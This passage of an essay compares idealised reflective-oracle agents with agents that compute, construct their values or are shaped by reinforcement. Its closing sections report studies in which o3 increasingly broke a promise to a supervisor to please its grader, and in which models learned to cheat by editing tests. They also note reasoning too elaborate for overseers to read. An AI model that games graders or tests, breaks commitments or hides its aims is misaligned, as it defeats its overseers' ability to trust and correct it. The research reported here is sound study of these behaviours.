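If the perfect reasoner is a first approximation, as Fallenstein and colleagues hold, the comparison with friction suggests a way to test whether free computation is a harmless simplification. Leaving out friction is harmless if adding a small amount changes the results only slightly.

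The free-computation model is a fairly good approximation of a game in which computation reduces a player's payoff. If carrying out a player's equilibrium strategy from the free game reduces their payoff by at most *c*, that strategy is still within *c* of the best they can do. The coins in Matching Pennies are an example. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also fits this bound, even though a reduction of 0.01 for counting changes the outcome from constant defection to constant cooperation. Even when counting is free, two Tit for Tat players are only 0.006 away from a best response. A small reduction can change which of several nearly optimal outcomes is exactly optimal, and we can't tell from an exact equilibrium how many others were close.

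This defence covers only the effort of carrying out a strategy. Finding the strategy may, in the worst case, take more work than any real player can do, even if each step takes very little. The defence is therefore strong for a small game whose equilibrium is easy to find, but weak for a problem where most of the difficulty is in working out what to do.

Limit-computability partly answers Wyeth's worry about a "theory of nothing", because real programs can at least approach some reflective oracles. The related worry remains that the result of adding computing power depends on who gets it first. In Ann and Bob's search, the two use the same guesses if they always stop at the same stage, but if one always gets further, they can disagree for as long as the search keeps going back to revise earlier guesses.

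Wyeth and colleagues are cautiously hopeful that reflective oracles can model people. People have roughly comparable computing power, and because that power is limited, their reasoning about each other has to stop somewhere. The paper suggests a reflective oracle as one model of how it stops. This model is demanding because it requires everyone's reasoning to stop at mutually consistent beliefs. A person who thinks "she expects me to play heads, so she'll play tails" may stop there because they are tired, and the belief they stop at may be wrong.

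A theory of agents with limited computing is also hard to build. Wyeth argues that a complete one would have to describe something like the best possible program for every physical machine, and that even an approximate version would solve artificial intelligence in practice. Some current proposals for handling uncertainty about calculations outperform every polynomial-time heuristic but take exponential time themselves. If the standard is that high, failing to meet it is not enough reason to criticize the oracle model.

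Critics can fault the assumption of free computation for what it leads us to expect. The assumption does no harm in showing that equally powerful agents can predict each other without contradiction, since Matching Pennies is paradoxical even for players with unlimited computation. But it does a lot of harm when we study whether an agent should think for longer, whether two players will settle on the same answer, or whether anyone can find the equilibrium at all. An oracle agent never faces these questions, so it isn't even a rough approximation of a real agent that does.

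## Whether utilities must be known in advance

The critic also complained that the oracle agent knows its utilities before it starts to deliberate, when it should have to search for them. "Known in advance" can mean four things:

- Somebody has written the value of every outcome in a table.
- The agent knows the payoffs of the game it is playing.
- The agent knows how each outcome scores by its own goals, without having to work it out.
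- Every outcome has a settled value before the agent has searched, learned or reflected.

The agent that Fallenstein and colleagues described in 2015 has a table of utilities, known payoffs, scores worked out without counting the computation, and values settled in advance. A small change to its code removes the table, and later work on unknown games removed the known payoffs. The oracle works out the scores, so objecting to that feature means objecting to the model's uncounted computation. The settled values are much harder to remove, because the model cannot represent values that don't exist until the agent has looked for them.

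### Comparing values that nobody has listed

The 2015 agent's comparison machine, E, looks up two utilities in a table and uses their difference to set the bias of a coin, so the table must be finite and contain only rational numbers. Neither restriction is necessary, because an oracle machine V(a) can replace the table. V(a) must be certain to halt and must output 1 with probability equal to the utility of action a, but nobody needs to know that probability.

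A new comparison machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it runs V(1) and outputs the result. On tails, it runs V(0) and outputs the opposite of the result. It therefore outputs 1 with probability

½ × U(1) + ½ × (1 − U(0)) = (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2

E outputs 1 with the same probability, so the agent can still pick the better action with one query about whether that probability is above one half. The theorem about Nash equilibria still holds, because it depends only on the probability that each player's comparison machine outputs 1.

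Suppose an agent is choosing between two careers, law (action 0) and music (action 1). V(a) could simulate a whole life in career a, ask the simulated person whether it was worth it, and output 1 for yes. If the answer is yes for 70% of lives in music and 60% of lives in law, the new machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. The agent therefore chooses music, even though its code doesn't contain the 70% or 60% figures.

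V(a) can also express preferences that no table of outcomes can. Suppose a parent has one prize for two children and cares only that both have a fair chance at it. If an outcome records only which child gets the prize, the two outcomes are equally good, and a table gives the parent no reason to toss a coin rather than pick a child. But V(a) can simulate the allocation twice and output 1 if the winners differ. That happens half the time if the parent tosses a coin and never if the parent always picks the same child, so the parent tosses the coin.

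A commenter on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* thinks expected utility theory is mistaken for a related reason. The theory assumes that once an agent has observed something, it stops caring about the possible worlds in which it would have observed something else. If the coin came down in favor of the elder child, a parent like that would toss it again, because the younger child would no longer have a chance and the parent would have the same reason to toss the coin as before.

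### Unknown payoffs and unknown scores

In Wyeth and colleagues' results on unknown games, what each player observes every round includes a reward between 0 and 1. A player may not know that an action will bring a reward of 0.8, but when it sees 0.8 it knows exactly how good that is, because it is never uncertain about wanting more reward.

People rarely get such a signal. After a year in a new career, someone has a salary, some good and bad days, and the opinions of colleagues, and still has to judge from these how good the career is.

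*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's reward signal with a utility function that assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations. This is partly for safety, since an agent that maximises reward might try to gain power in ways that harm its creators, whatever rewards they chose. The new agent can have many more kinds of goal, such as seeking out surprising observations, but its designer still has to supply the utility function.

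An agent can have a clear goal without knowing how an outcome scores. A chess player wants to win but may be unable to tell whether sacrificing a rook leads to a win. The rules determine the answer, so V(a) can contain the whole calculation and the agent can make its one query. Utilities of this kind must be computable, but the agent doesn't need to know them in advance. The remaining objection is that the model ignores the time and computation the agent would need.

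### Values that reflection has to produce

Some values, unlike the scoring of a chess game, are not known in advance. Suppose a woman looking for a flat thinks at first that size matters most, but realises after ten viewings that she cares most about light. She may always have preferred light and discovered this through the viewings, or she may have had no preference about light until she stood in a few dark kitchens.

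*What are we assuming about utility functions?* sets out a hypothesis under which the first description would be right, namely that each person's values would converge to some utility function if they had enough time and resources to reflect. If so, reflection looks like one more calculation, since V(a) can simulate the person reflecting and base its output on their final judgement.

But V(a) has to halt, and a simulated person's reflection may never end. Suppose the person, reflecting on a life in music, decides in favour of it in 50% of runs, against it in 20%, and never decides in the other 30%. The value the oracle assigns to music may then be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. If law is worth 0.6 for certain, either answer to the agent's query is permissible. The oracle's answer then determines the career, though nothing in the agent's values or reflection favours that career over the other.

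Reflection might also converge without the person being able to tell. Someone who changes their mind a finite number of times has a final opinion, but they can never be sure they have reached it. V(a) would have to stop somewhere and use the current opinion. A reflective oracle can't find the final opinion in general, because doing so would also solve the halting problem.

The result might also depend on the order in which the person meets the arguments. V(a) could sample an order at random, which would make the agent's utility an average over all the orders. But then the modeller has decided that the agent values this average, and the person might disagree.

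In *Another argument against maximizer centric alignment*, the 2024 debate in which the critic made these complaints, one participant distinguished two claims that bear on the same issue. The weaker claim, which may be true, is that maximising expected utility is a good description of powerful agents. The much stronger claim is that an AI will have an explicit utility function from the moment it is turned on and will maximise that function from then on. The stronger claim would rule out an AI that learns its values, while the weaker one could be true of an agent that has finished learning them.

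*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) describes an agent, sometimes called a wrapper mind, that fits the stronger claim. It has a fixed utility function with a planner wrapped around it, and no feedback can change the function. One can combine any planner with any compatible function. The oracle agent is also built this way, since we can swap V for another machine with different values without changing the rest of the agent's code.

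### Preferences without complete worlds

Abram Demski argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that a rational agent can have coherent preferences without the kind of utility function required by a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a utility function gives each world a number, and a program can compute that number to any desired accuracy. An agent that cares about beauty would then need a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

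Demski prefers a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent values events. An event can be as vague as "we go to the seaside", and it need not be built from complete worlds. The main requirement is that an event's value is the average of the values of the different ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. If the trip is worth 0.8 in sunshine and 0.4 in rain, and the chance of sunshine is 75%, then the trip is worth 0.7. The agent can later divide rain into drizzle and storms, but it can value the trip without doing so.

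Demski shows what this makes possible with the example of a button that the agent may push on any day. With his numbers rescaled, pushing the button has utility 1, whenever it happens, and never pushing it has utility 0. No program can compute this utility from the history of the world, because the push may still come after any number of days without one.

An agent that assigns values to events needs only a probability that it will ever push the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 that it never pushes the button, 3/8 that it does so on the first day, 3/16 on the second, and so on, halving each day. Its situation is worth 0.75 at the start, 0.6 after one day without a push and about 0.43 after two. Pushing the button raises that value to 1, so the agent pushes it immediately.

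The oracle agent may do worse and never push the button. The obvious V(a) simulates the future and outputs 1 if the agent pushes the button, but runs forever if the agent never does. The oracle may therefore assign an endless wait a value of 1, the same as pushing. It can then answer "wait" every day without breaking any of its conditions.

Demski doesn't claim to have solved the problem of procrastination. His preferred version of the view replaces the utility function with a quantity the agent keeps estimating, as it estimates unproved mathematical claims in logical induction. If delay has some real benefit, such an agent may put off pushing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually push it. Demski points out that this belief is coherent, because logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether a process will ever stop.

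A critical review of the essay gives an example in which valuing events doesn't help. A program is chosen at random at the start, and on day *n* the button is pushed if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. Each day's result is easy to work out. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is Chaitin's constant, the chance that a random program halts, and no program can compute that to arbitrary accuracy. The agent therefore can't compute the value of its situation, even though it only has to value an event.

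The reviewer agrees that preferences should be about things an agent cares about rather than quarks. But the essay doesn't specify the language for describing events or how their values change as the agent learns. The reviewer points to another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, that addresses the problem and keeps a utility function. Demski later said that he had set up a false dichotomy for illustration, and that the essay made separate points about beliefs, utilities and computability.

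Jeffrey and Bolker's framework allows an agent to have preferences before it has a complete utility function, but it is less clear that it allows the agent to form new preferences. If the agent changes its mind only by learning that events have happened, then the value it gives the seaside trip after hearing the forecast is the value it already gave to "the trip, with that forecast". All its future opinions are contained in its present ones. This doesn't fit the woman who had never thought about light in a kitchen, because she had no earlier opinion about it.

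Logical induction is more flexible here because an agent's estimates can change when it thinks for longer, even if it learns nothing new from outside. Of the alternatives, this comes closest to the critic's idea of utility as the result of a search. But logical induction only requires that the estimates not be too easy to exploit, so we can predict much less about what the agent will end up wanting.

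### When the predictions run out

Some of the hypotheses that Wyeth and Hutter's AIXI agent considers are programs that predict its observations for a while and then stop. One can interpret the stop as the agent's death, in which case the utility function must also give a value to histories that end, or as ignorance about what happens next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the probability lost when programs stop usually matches the chance of death, and they explore the second interpretation.

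To represent ignorance, they consider every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures, and value a strategy by its expected utility in the worst case. Suppose one action always earns 1, while another earns 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the predictions means death, with no further rewards, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3.

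Under the second interpretation, the pessimist assumes the lowest possible reward after the predictions end, which is 1 per round because the only rewards in this example are 1 and 2. The risky action then earns at least 1 every round and an extra 1 for as long as the predictions last, which makes it worth 4/3. The agent now chooses differently, even though its utility for complete histories is the same.

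A reflective oracle would fill in the missing probability. If we instead applied Wyeth and Hutter's rule to the career whose value could be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, the agent would value it at 0.5 and choose law. It also wouldn't put off pushing the button forever, because it would value an endless wait at 0. This seems better than letting the oracle choose arbitrarily, though Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

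However, their agent always knows its own utility function, which is fixed from the start, and is uncertain about what will happen. The function must also be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future have almost no effect on utility. Without this condition, there may be no best strategy. In one of their examples, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* for first taking an action at time *t*, so it always does better to wait one more step. The button's utility isn't continuous either, since a push can come arbitrarily late and still have its full effect on utility.

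### Agents that are unsure what they value

A defender can reply that the model already allows for uncertainty about values, because each hypothesis in the world program could include a utility function.

Suppose someone is 60% confident that they are the kind of person for whom music would be worth 0.9, and thinks it would otherwise be worth 0.2. Law is worth 0.6 either way. The expected value of music is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, so an oracle agent with these beliefs chooses music.

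The agent can also investigate which kind of person it is. If a short trial would reveal this, the agent could choose music in the first case and law in the second, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. It would therefore give up as much as 0.16 for the trial. This looks a lot like the search that the critic said was missing, and it requires no new theory.

The reply requires the agent to have a true utility function to find, and it has a problem even then. Suppose we halve the numbers for the person who is suited to music, so that music is worth 0.45 to them and law 0.3. This doesn't change their preferences, but music is now worth 0.35 on average and law 0.42, so the agent chooses law. Neither utility function determines how its numbers compare with the other's, so the modeller has to decide.

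The modeller also has to specify what would count as evidence about an agent's utilities. A hypothesis about the weather predicts rain or sunshine, but two different hypotheses about what an agent values may make the same predictions. For example, "I value music more than law" and "I value law more but enjoy music" could lead to the same feelings and behaviour, in which case no trial could tell them apart.

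The reply fails when the choice creates the values. Suppose that after ten years in either career, the person would rate that career 0.9 and the other 0.3. A trial then has no hidden fact to uncover. V(a) could use the later person's rating, but then the two careers would be equally good, and a drug that makes people content with anything would be better than both. Or it could use the present person's rating, but the present person hasn't formed one yet. Any other rule for weighing the two careers would be a further value judgement that the model would need in advance.

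Alexei, the video game player in Demski and Garrabrant's survey, can gather information to rule out games he might be playing, but he never uses it to change how he thinks. He can treat himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom". An agent that puts its uncertainty about values into the world program is similar. It treats its values as facts about the game and looks for evidence about them, but the rule for weighing them is outside the game, so nothing that happens in the game can change it.

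### Preferences that come from reasons

There is also a philosophical case against treating preferences as given. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. The paper criticizes the common assumption that an AI should satisfy people's preferences, but the argument applies to theories of rational choice in general. Expected utility theory defines when a set of preferences is consistent, but it doesn't cover how reasons should shape those preferences or which ones are acceptable.

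If people construct their preferences, they may not have finished doing so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasise that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Someone may find neither a career in law nor one in music better, without finding them equally good. One can test for this by adding a small bonus to one option, such as an extra $100 a year in law. The bonus would settle the choice if the careers were exactly equal, but it wouldn't for most people who are torn between two careers.

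The oracle agent can't be torn in this way, because even the smallest bonus breaks a tie between its actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one alternative, giving each option a range of utilities. If music is worth 0.3 to 0.9 and law 0.5 to 0.7, neither range is entirely above the other, and a small bonus doesn't change that.

An oracle agent could have a list of utility functions and make one query for each. It would prefer music only if every answer favoured music. If the answers differed, it would need some other way to choose, and the theorem that it maximises expected utility doesn't provide one. Another commenter on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* notes that Robert Aumann worked out a version of utility theory that doesn't assume an agent can compare every pair of options, but in that version utility functions are no longer unique.

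The same commenter thinks people rely on expected utility because there are no good formal theories of goal-directed agents that assume less. Another argues that an agent that maximises expected utility may be close to stable when it examines and modifies itself, so if we know its utility function, we have some hope of predicting what it will do later. Both are good reasons to study such agents first, but the second applies only to an agent that already has a utility function to preserve. Someone who is still working out what they want may have good reason to change when they examine themselves, and a theory that starts from stable values can't explain how they should change.

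## Whether agents aim at utility or are shaped by reinforcement

The critic's deepest complaint is that in real agents, something like utility reinforces behaviour instead of being its target. So even an agent whose values are fully settled might not act by working out which action scores highest. The two accounts often predict the same actions, but they differ when the score changes and, less obviously, in Matching Pennies.

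### How a reward can shape behaviour without being its goal

The distinction comes from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner was writing about reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm uses that reward to adjust the program. Textbooks often describe such a program as trying to maximise its reward. Turner argues that this description confuses what the training algorithm does with what the trained program aims at.

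The essay is about policy-gradient methods. The program contains adjustable numbers that determine the probability of each action in each situation, and it picks an action at random with those probabilities. If a reward follows, the training algorithm changes the numbers slightly so that the program becomes more likely to take that action in similar situations. A larger reward produces a larger change.

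Suppose a robot that sees litter is equally likely to pick it up or walk past, and someone presses a button that gives it a reward of 1 whenever it picks some up. In the simplest version, with one adjustable number and a step size of 1, the first reward raises the probability of picking up litter from 0.5 to 0.62, and the second raises it to 0.71. The reward's only effect is to adjust that number, so the robot can come to pick up litter very reliably without containing any estimate of the reward or any representation of the button.

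Turner argues that even if the robot later learned what the button does, it would have no particular reason to press it. Its past rewards strengthened a tendency to deal with litter, while pressing the button would only reinforce button-pressing. A robot that cared about litter would even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so would make it care less about litter.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. He doesn't rule out such agents. If an agent already acts because it expects a reward, the reward will strengthen that way of thinking too.

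One objection is that training selects programs that get a lot of reward, so it should produce programs that aim at reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If a robot's goal is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things. Some theorems show that reinforcement learning converges on the behaviour with the highest reward, but Turner thinks they don't apply to real agents, which can't try every action because some would kill them.

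Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward but says that, as far as he knows, it isn't the limit of any real agent trained by reinforcement. The same doubt applies to reflective AIXI and the oracle agent.

### Programs that do pursue a score

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the program chooses actions without simulating their results. The defender in the 2024 debate relied on this limit and gave Monte Carlo tree search as an example of a program that does aim at a score. A robot using tree search would simulate both picking up the litter and walking past it, compare the scores of the results, and choose the action with the higher score.

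We can tell the two robots apart by changing the score. Suppose we tell both robots that walking past litter is now worth 1 and picking it up is worth 0. The planning robot walks past the next piece of litter. The reinforced robot will probably pick it up, and keep doing so until enough new rewards have changed its habits. The oracle agent is like the planning robot, because a new table of utilities changes its answer at the next query.

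The defender seems right that whether an agent aims at utility or is shaped by reinforcement depends on how people build it, not on whether it is part of the world. It is less clear how many systems Turner's argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

But the critic's complaint doesn't depend on Turner being right about most algorithms. A general theory of how real-world agents are motivated should cover both robots, and the oracle model covers only the one that plans.

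### Two reinforced players in Matching Pennies

Reinforcement doesn't always lead players to the equilibrium eventually, as Matching Pennies shows, so a game theorist can't ignore how players learn.

Suppose both players use multiplicative weights, a simple reinforcement rule. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) say in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* that researchers have rediscovered it many times. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of each action by *e* raised to the power of that action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. (The payoff can also be multiplied by a step size, which is 1 here.) Actions that would have done well become more likely. The player never works out a best reply and has no model of the opponent.

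Suppose the first player starts by choosing heads with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. We use each action's average payoff against the opponent's current probabilities. Heads and tails both earn the first player 0.5, so the first player's probabilities stay the same. The second player wins when the choices differ, so heads earns 0.4 and tails 0.6. The second player's new probability of heads is therefore

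0.5 × *e*^0.4 / (0.5 × *e*^0.4 + 0.5 × *e*^0.6) = 0.45

Heads now earns the first player only 0.45, while tails earns 0.55, so the first player starts to move towards tails. Repeating the calculation gives these probabilities:

| Updates so far | First player: heads | Second player: heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
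| 7 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 14 | 0.84 | 0.53 |

The players cycle around the equilibrium. While the first player favours heads, the second shifts towards tails. The first then shifts towards tails too, and the second moves back towards heads. After 14 updates they have completed almost exactly one cycle. The second player's probability of heads is close to one half again, but the first player's is now 0.84 instead of 0.6, so the next cycle will be wider.

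Two oracle agents would each choose heads with probability one half in every round, so neither could be exploited, but the reinforced players can be. After 14 updates, an opponent who knew the first player's probabilities could win 84% of the time by choosing tails.

### What researchers have proved about these dynamics

The outward spiral occurs with other numbers too. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If such a game has an equilibrium in which every action has a positive probability, multiplicative weights moves the players away from it and towards the edge, where some action's probability is close to zero. The same happens under a wider family of rules that includes gradient descent, and even if the steps shrink over time. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) also shows that in almost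 all games of this type, play doesn't stay within a reasonable range of a mixed equilibrium.

The spiral occurs because the players adjust in separate steps. If they adjusted continuously, play would keep returning close to where it started. Cheung (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that any constant step size, however small, drives play to the edge.

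The players' average probabilities of heads are much closer to equilibrium, at 0.50 and 0.55 over the first 14 rounds above. This is because, in each round of Matching Pennies, the logarithm of the first player's odds of heads changes by the second player's probability of heads minus their probability of tails. So if the second player favoured heads on average for a long time, the first would end up choosing heads almost always, and the second would then turn to tails.

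A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by choosing the best single action in every round. As *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) explains, if the players' total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* shows that regret can grow this slowly even while play moves away from equilibrium. When the players use gradient descent and have two actions each, both randomise in only a finite number of rounds, yet their regret still grows slowly enough for their average strategies to converge.

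The equilibrium can correctly predict how often each player chooses heads in the long run but misdescribe what either player is doing in a given round. Those frequencies may be all an economist needs to predict totals, but they aren't enough for the oracle's defenders, because their result is about the players' actual strategies.

According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), even the averages approach only coarse correlated equilibria in games where the players' interests aren't directly opposed. In these equilibria, no player would gain by committing to a single action before learning the mediator's recommendation, but a player might gain by ignoring a particular recommendation.

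In the calculation above, each player could also see the opponent's probabilities, but real players see only the opponent's actions. Bailey and colleagues found that when players draw their actions at random and update on the actions drawn, they leave the equilibrium even if they start exactly there. In the long run they spend almost all their time on nearly deterministic strategies. An observer would see long streaks of heads and of tails from each player, whereas the equilibrium predicts independent coin flips.

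A small change to the rule brings the players back towards one half. In the optimistic version, a player extrapolates from the last two payoffs. For example, heads would have earned the first player 0.50 in the first round and 0.45 in the second, so the player updates as though heads had earned 0.40, and shifts towards tails sooner. Starting from 0.6 and 0.5 with the same step size, both players are within 0.01 of one half after 14 updates.

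Earlier work had proved that optimistic players converge to equilibrium, but convergence can be extremely slow. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which the players are still far from equilibrium at the end. The paper attributes the delay to equilibria near the edge of the strategy space, such as one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, where the correction that pulls the players inwards becomes very weak.

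Reinforcement can therefore reach a mixed equilibrium, but only with a suitable rule and possibly after a long time. Bailey and Piliouras conclude that players would have to use methods carefully designed to find equilibria. The Bayesian learners discussed earlier also converge, but they need priors that cover everything an oracle machine can compute.

### Whether trained AI systems pursue reward

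Language models are a harder case than the litter robot, because they are trained on text about rewards and tests before reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in his essay that he hadn't yet analysed this case. If a model can already generate the thought "the tests will probably check for this", training can strengthen it when it leads to a higher score.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what language models believed about their reward and watched whether their behaviour changed, roughly as we did with the robots. The team, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, made two copies of each model and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work during training) favoured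 one thing and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so a copy couldn't simply imitate them. The two parties also had to be opposed, because in early trials with only one party, models inferred that the others must want the same thing.

The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its coding work only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise, each from about 300 trials:

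| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early in training** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late in training** | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it was given any documents as it did in the 87% case. The same trend appeared in trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Over training, the models sided more and more with the grader against users or leadership, but their behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

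The team also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for another model, Kimi K2.5.

A model with only fixed habits would behave the same way in both copies, so the late version of o3 wasn't acting from habit alone. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task to keep its promise, although in the documents leadership wanted the task done. This is close to the choice in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But the model was following what it thought the grader would approve of, and the experiment didn't test whether it would take control of the score itself. Højmark and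 colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

The rising trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The team checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please leadership and one to please users. The method gave the correct answer for the first two, but the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests.

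It is also unclear how deeply such documents change a model's beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied models that learn to cheat during reinforcement learning and then misbehave more in other ways. Across four or five training runs per setting, a prompting technique called inoculation reduced the wider misbehaviour. Implanting a belief with documents failed to give the same protection, even though behavioural tests suggested that the model held the belief. The documents worked when they taught a new association rather than overriding an old one. A small difference between two copies could therefore mean only that the documents had little effect, but this can't explain a difference as large as 87% against 9%.

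How often models think about their graders depends heavily on the situation. Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about the grader in 30–32% of o3's transcripts on tests designed to bring it out. In real use, according to a comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, reviewers confirmed reasoning about being tested or graded in only about 0.01% of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The commenter suspects the rates were higher at the time of o3.

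Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal what the model is aiming at. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers report that by the end of this type of training, the reasoning in some scenarios was so elaborate that they couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in training.

These findings weaken the contrast between the two kinds of agent. Reinforcement can produce a program that uses its beliefs about the score, so an agent can be shaped by reward and also aim at it. The findings don't show that the program compares the expected utilities of all its options, as the oracle agent does, or that it would follow the grader in every setting.

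### Why people fit the model badly

Steven Byrnes, who expects powerful future AIs to be ruthless planners, asks why people usually aren't. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he argues that human brains have an unusual kind of reward, which he calls Approval Reward. As well as rewarding us for eating when hungry, our brains reward us for what we imagine our friends and idols would think of us. Approval Reward responds to thoughts and plans even when nobody else can see them.

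Byrnes gives the example of an 18-year-old who plans to be a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. A utility maximiser would take the class because of its distant consequences. Byrnes thinks the student nearly always has a more immediate motive, such as pride in being on the way to becoming a doctor.

Approval Reward would also explain why people often welcome changes in their values. An agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to preserve that desire, since otherwise it might stop before finding a cure. But people mostly want to have desires that the people they admire would approve of, and these may include a desire to be open to change.

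Byrnes says that, under common assumptions, Approval Reward can't be fitted into models of utility maximisers in a way that produces its effects in humans. It doesn't fit the oracle model because utility there depends on the outcome of the world program, and the agent deliberates by making a single query, so it has no train of thought to be proud of.

This supports the critic's view of people, though Byrnes presents the brain mechanism as a hypothesis. It gives less support to the critic's view of agents in general, because Byrnes expects AIs built on reinforcement learning to lack Approval Reward unless designers deliberately add it, and therefore to plan much more like utility maximisers.

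### How far reinforcement explains the oracle's answers

In some games, reinforcement does lead players to behave like oracle agents. Suppose Ann and Bob use multiplicative weights in the coordination game. Ann starts by choosing up with probability 0.6, and Bob starts by choosing left with probability 0.5. Left then earns Bob more than right, so he moves towards left, which in turn moves Ann towards up. After ten updates, both probabilities are above 0.99. If Ann had started at 0.4, they would have ended at down-right.

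Under reinforcement, the players' starting habits select the equilibrium, whereas in the oracle model nothing about the players does. These habits could have come from earlier experience. We would also rarely see the equilibrium in which both players flip coins, because reinforcement makes any small imbalance grow.

The equilibrium of Matching Pennies has a weaker role when reinforcement shapes the players. At the equilibrium, neither player's strategy changes on average. But under ordinary multiplicative weights, players who start elsewhere don't converge to it, and even players who start there move away if they draw their actions at random.

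Players can also get stuck at a pair of strategies that is not an equilibrium. If both always choose heads, the second player loses every round and would gain by switching to tails. But the rule multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays zero and the player never switches. An oracle agent would switch at once, because it compares both actions whether or not it has ever tried them.

A reinforcement account therefore can't simply replace the oracle model or serve as its foundation. It explains how players come to approximate the oracle's answers in games like Ann and Bob's, and the long-run averages in Matching Pennies, but explaining the strategies themselves requires a specially designed rule or players who plan. The results on o3 suggest that reinforcement may sometimes produce agents closer to such planners. If so, the oracle model idealises what training produces rather than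 how training works.

Reinforcement alone also doesn't put an agent fully inside its world. The litter robot's reward comes from a person with a button, and the players' rewards come from a payoff table, so the source of value is still outside the agent. Multiplicative weights, as used here, also requires information about what the action not taken would have earned, and it doesn't account for the computation it uses. The critic's account changes what utility does, but it would have to solve these problems too.
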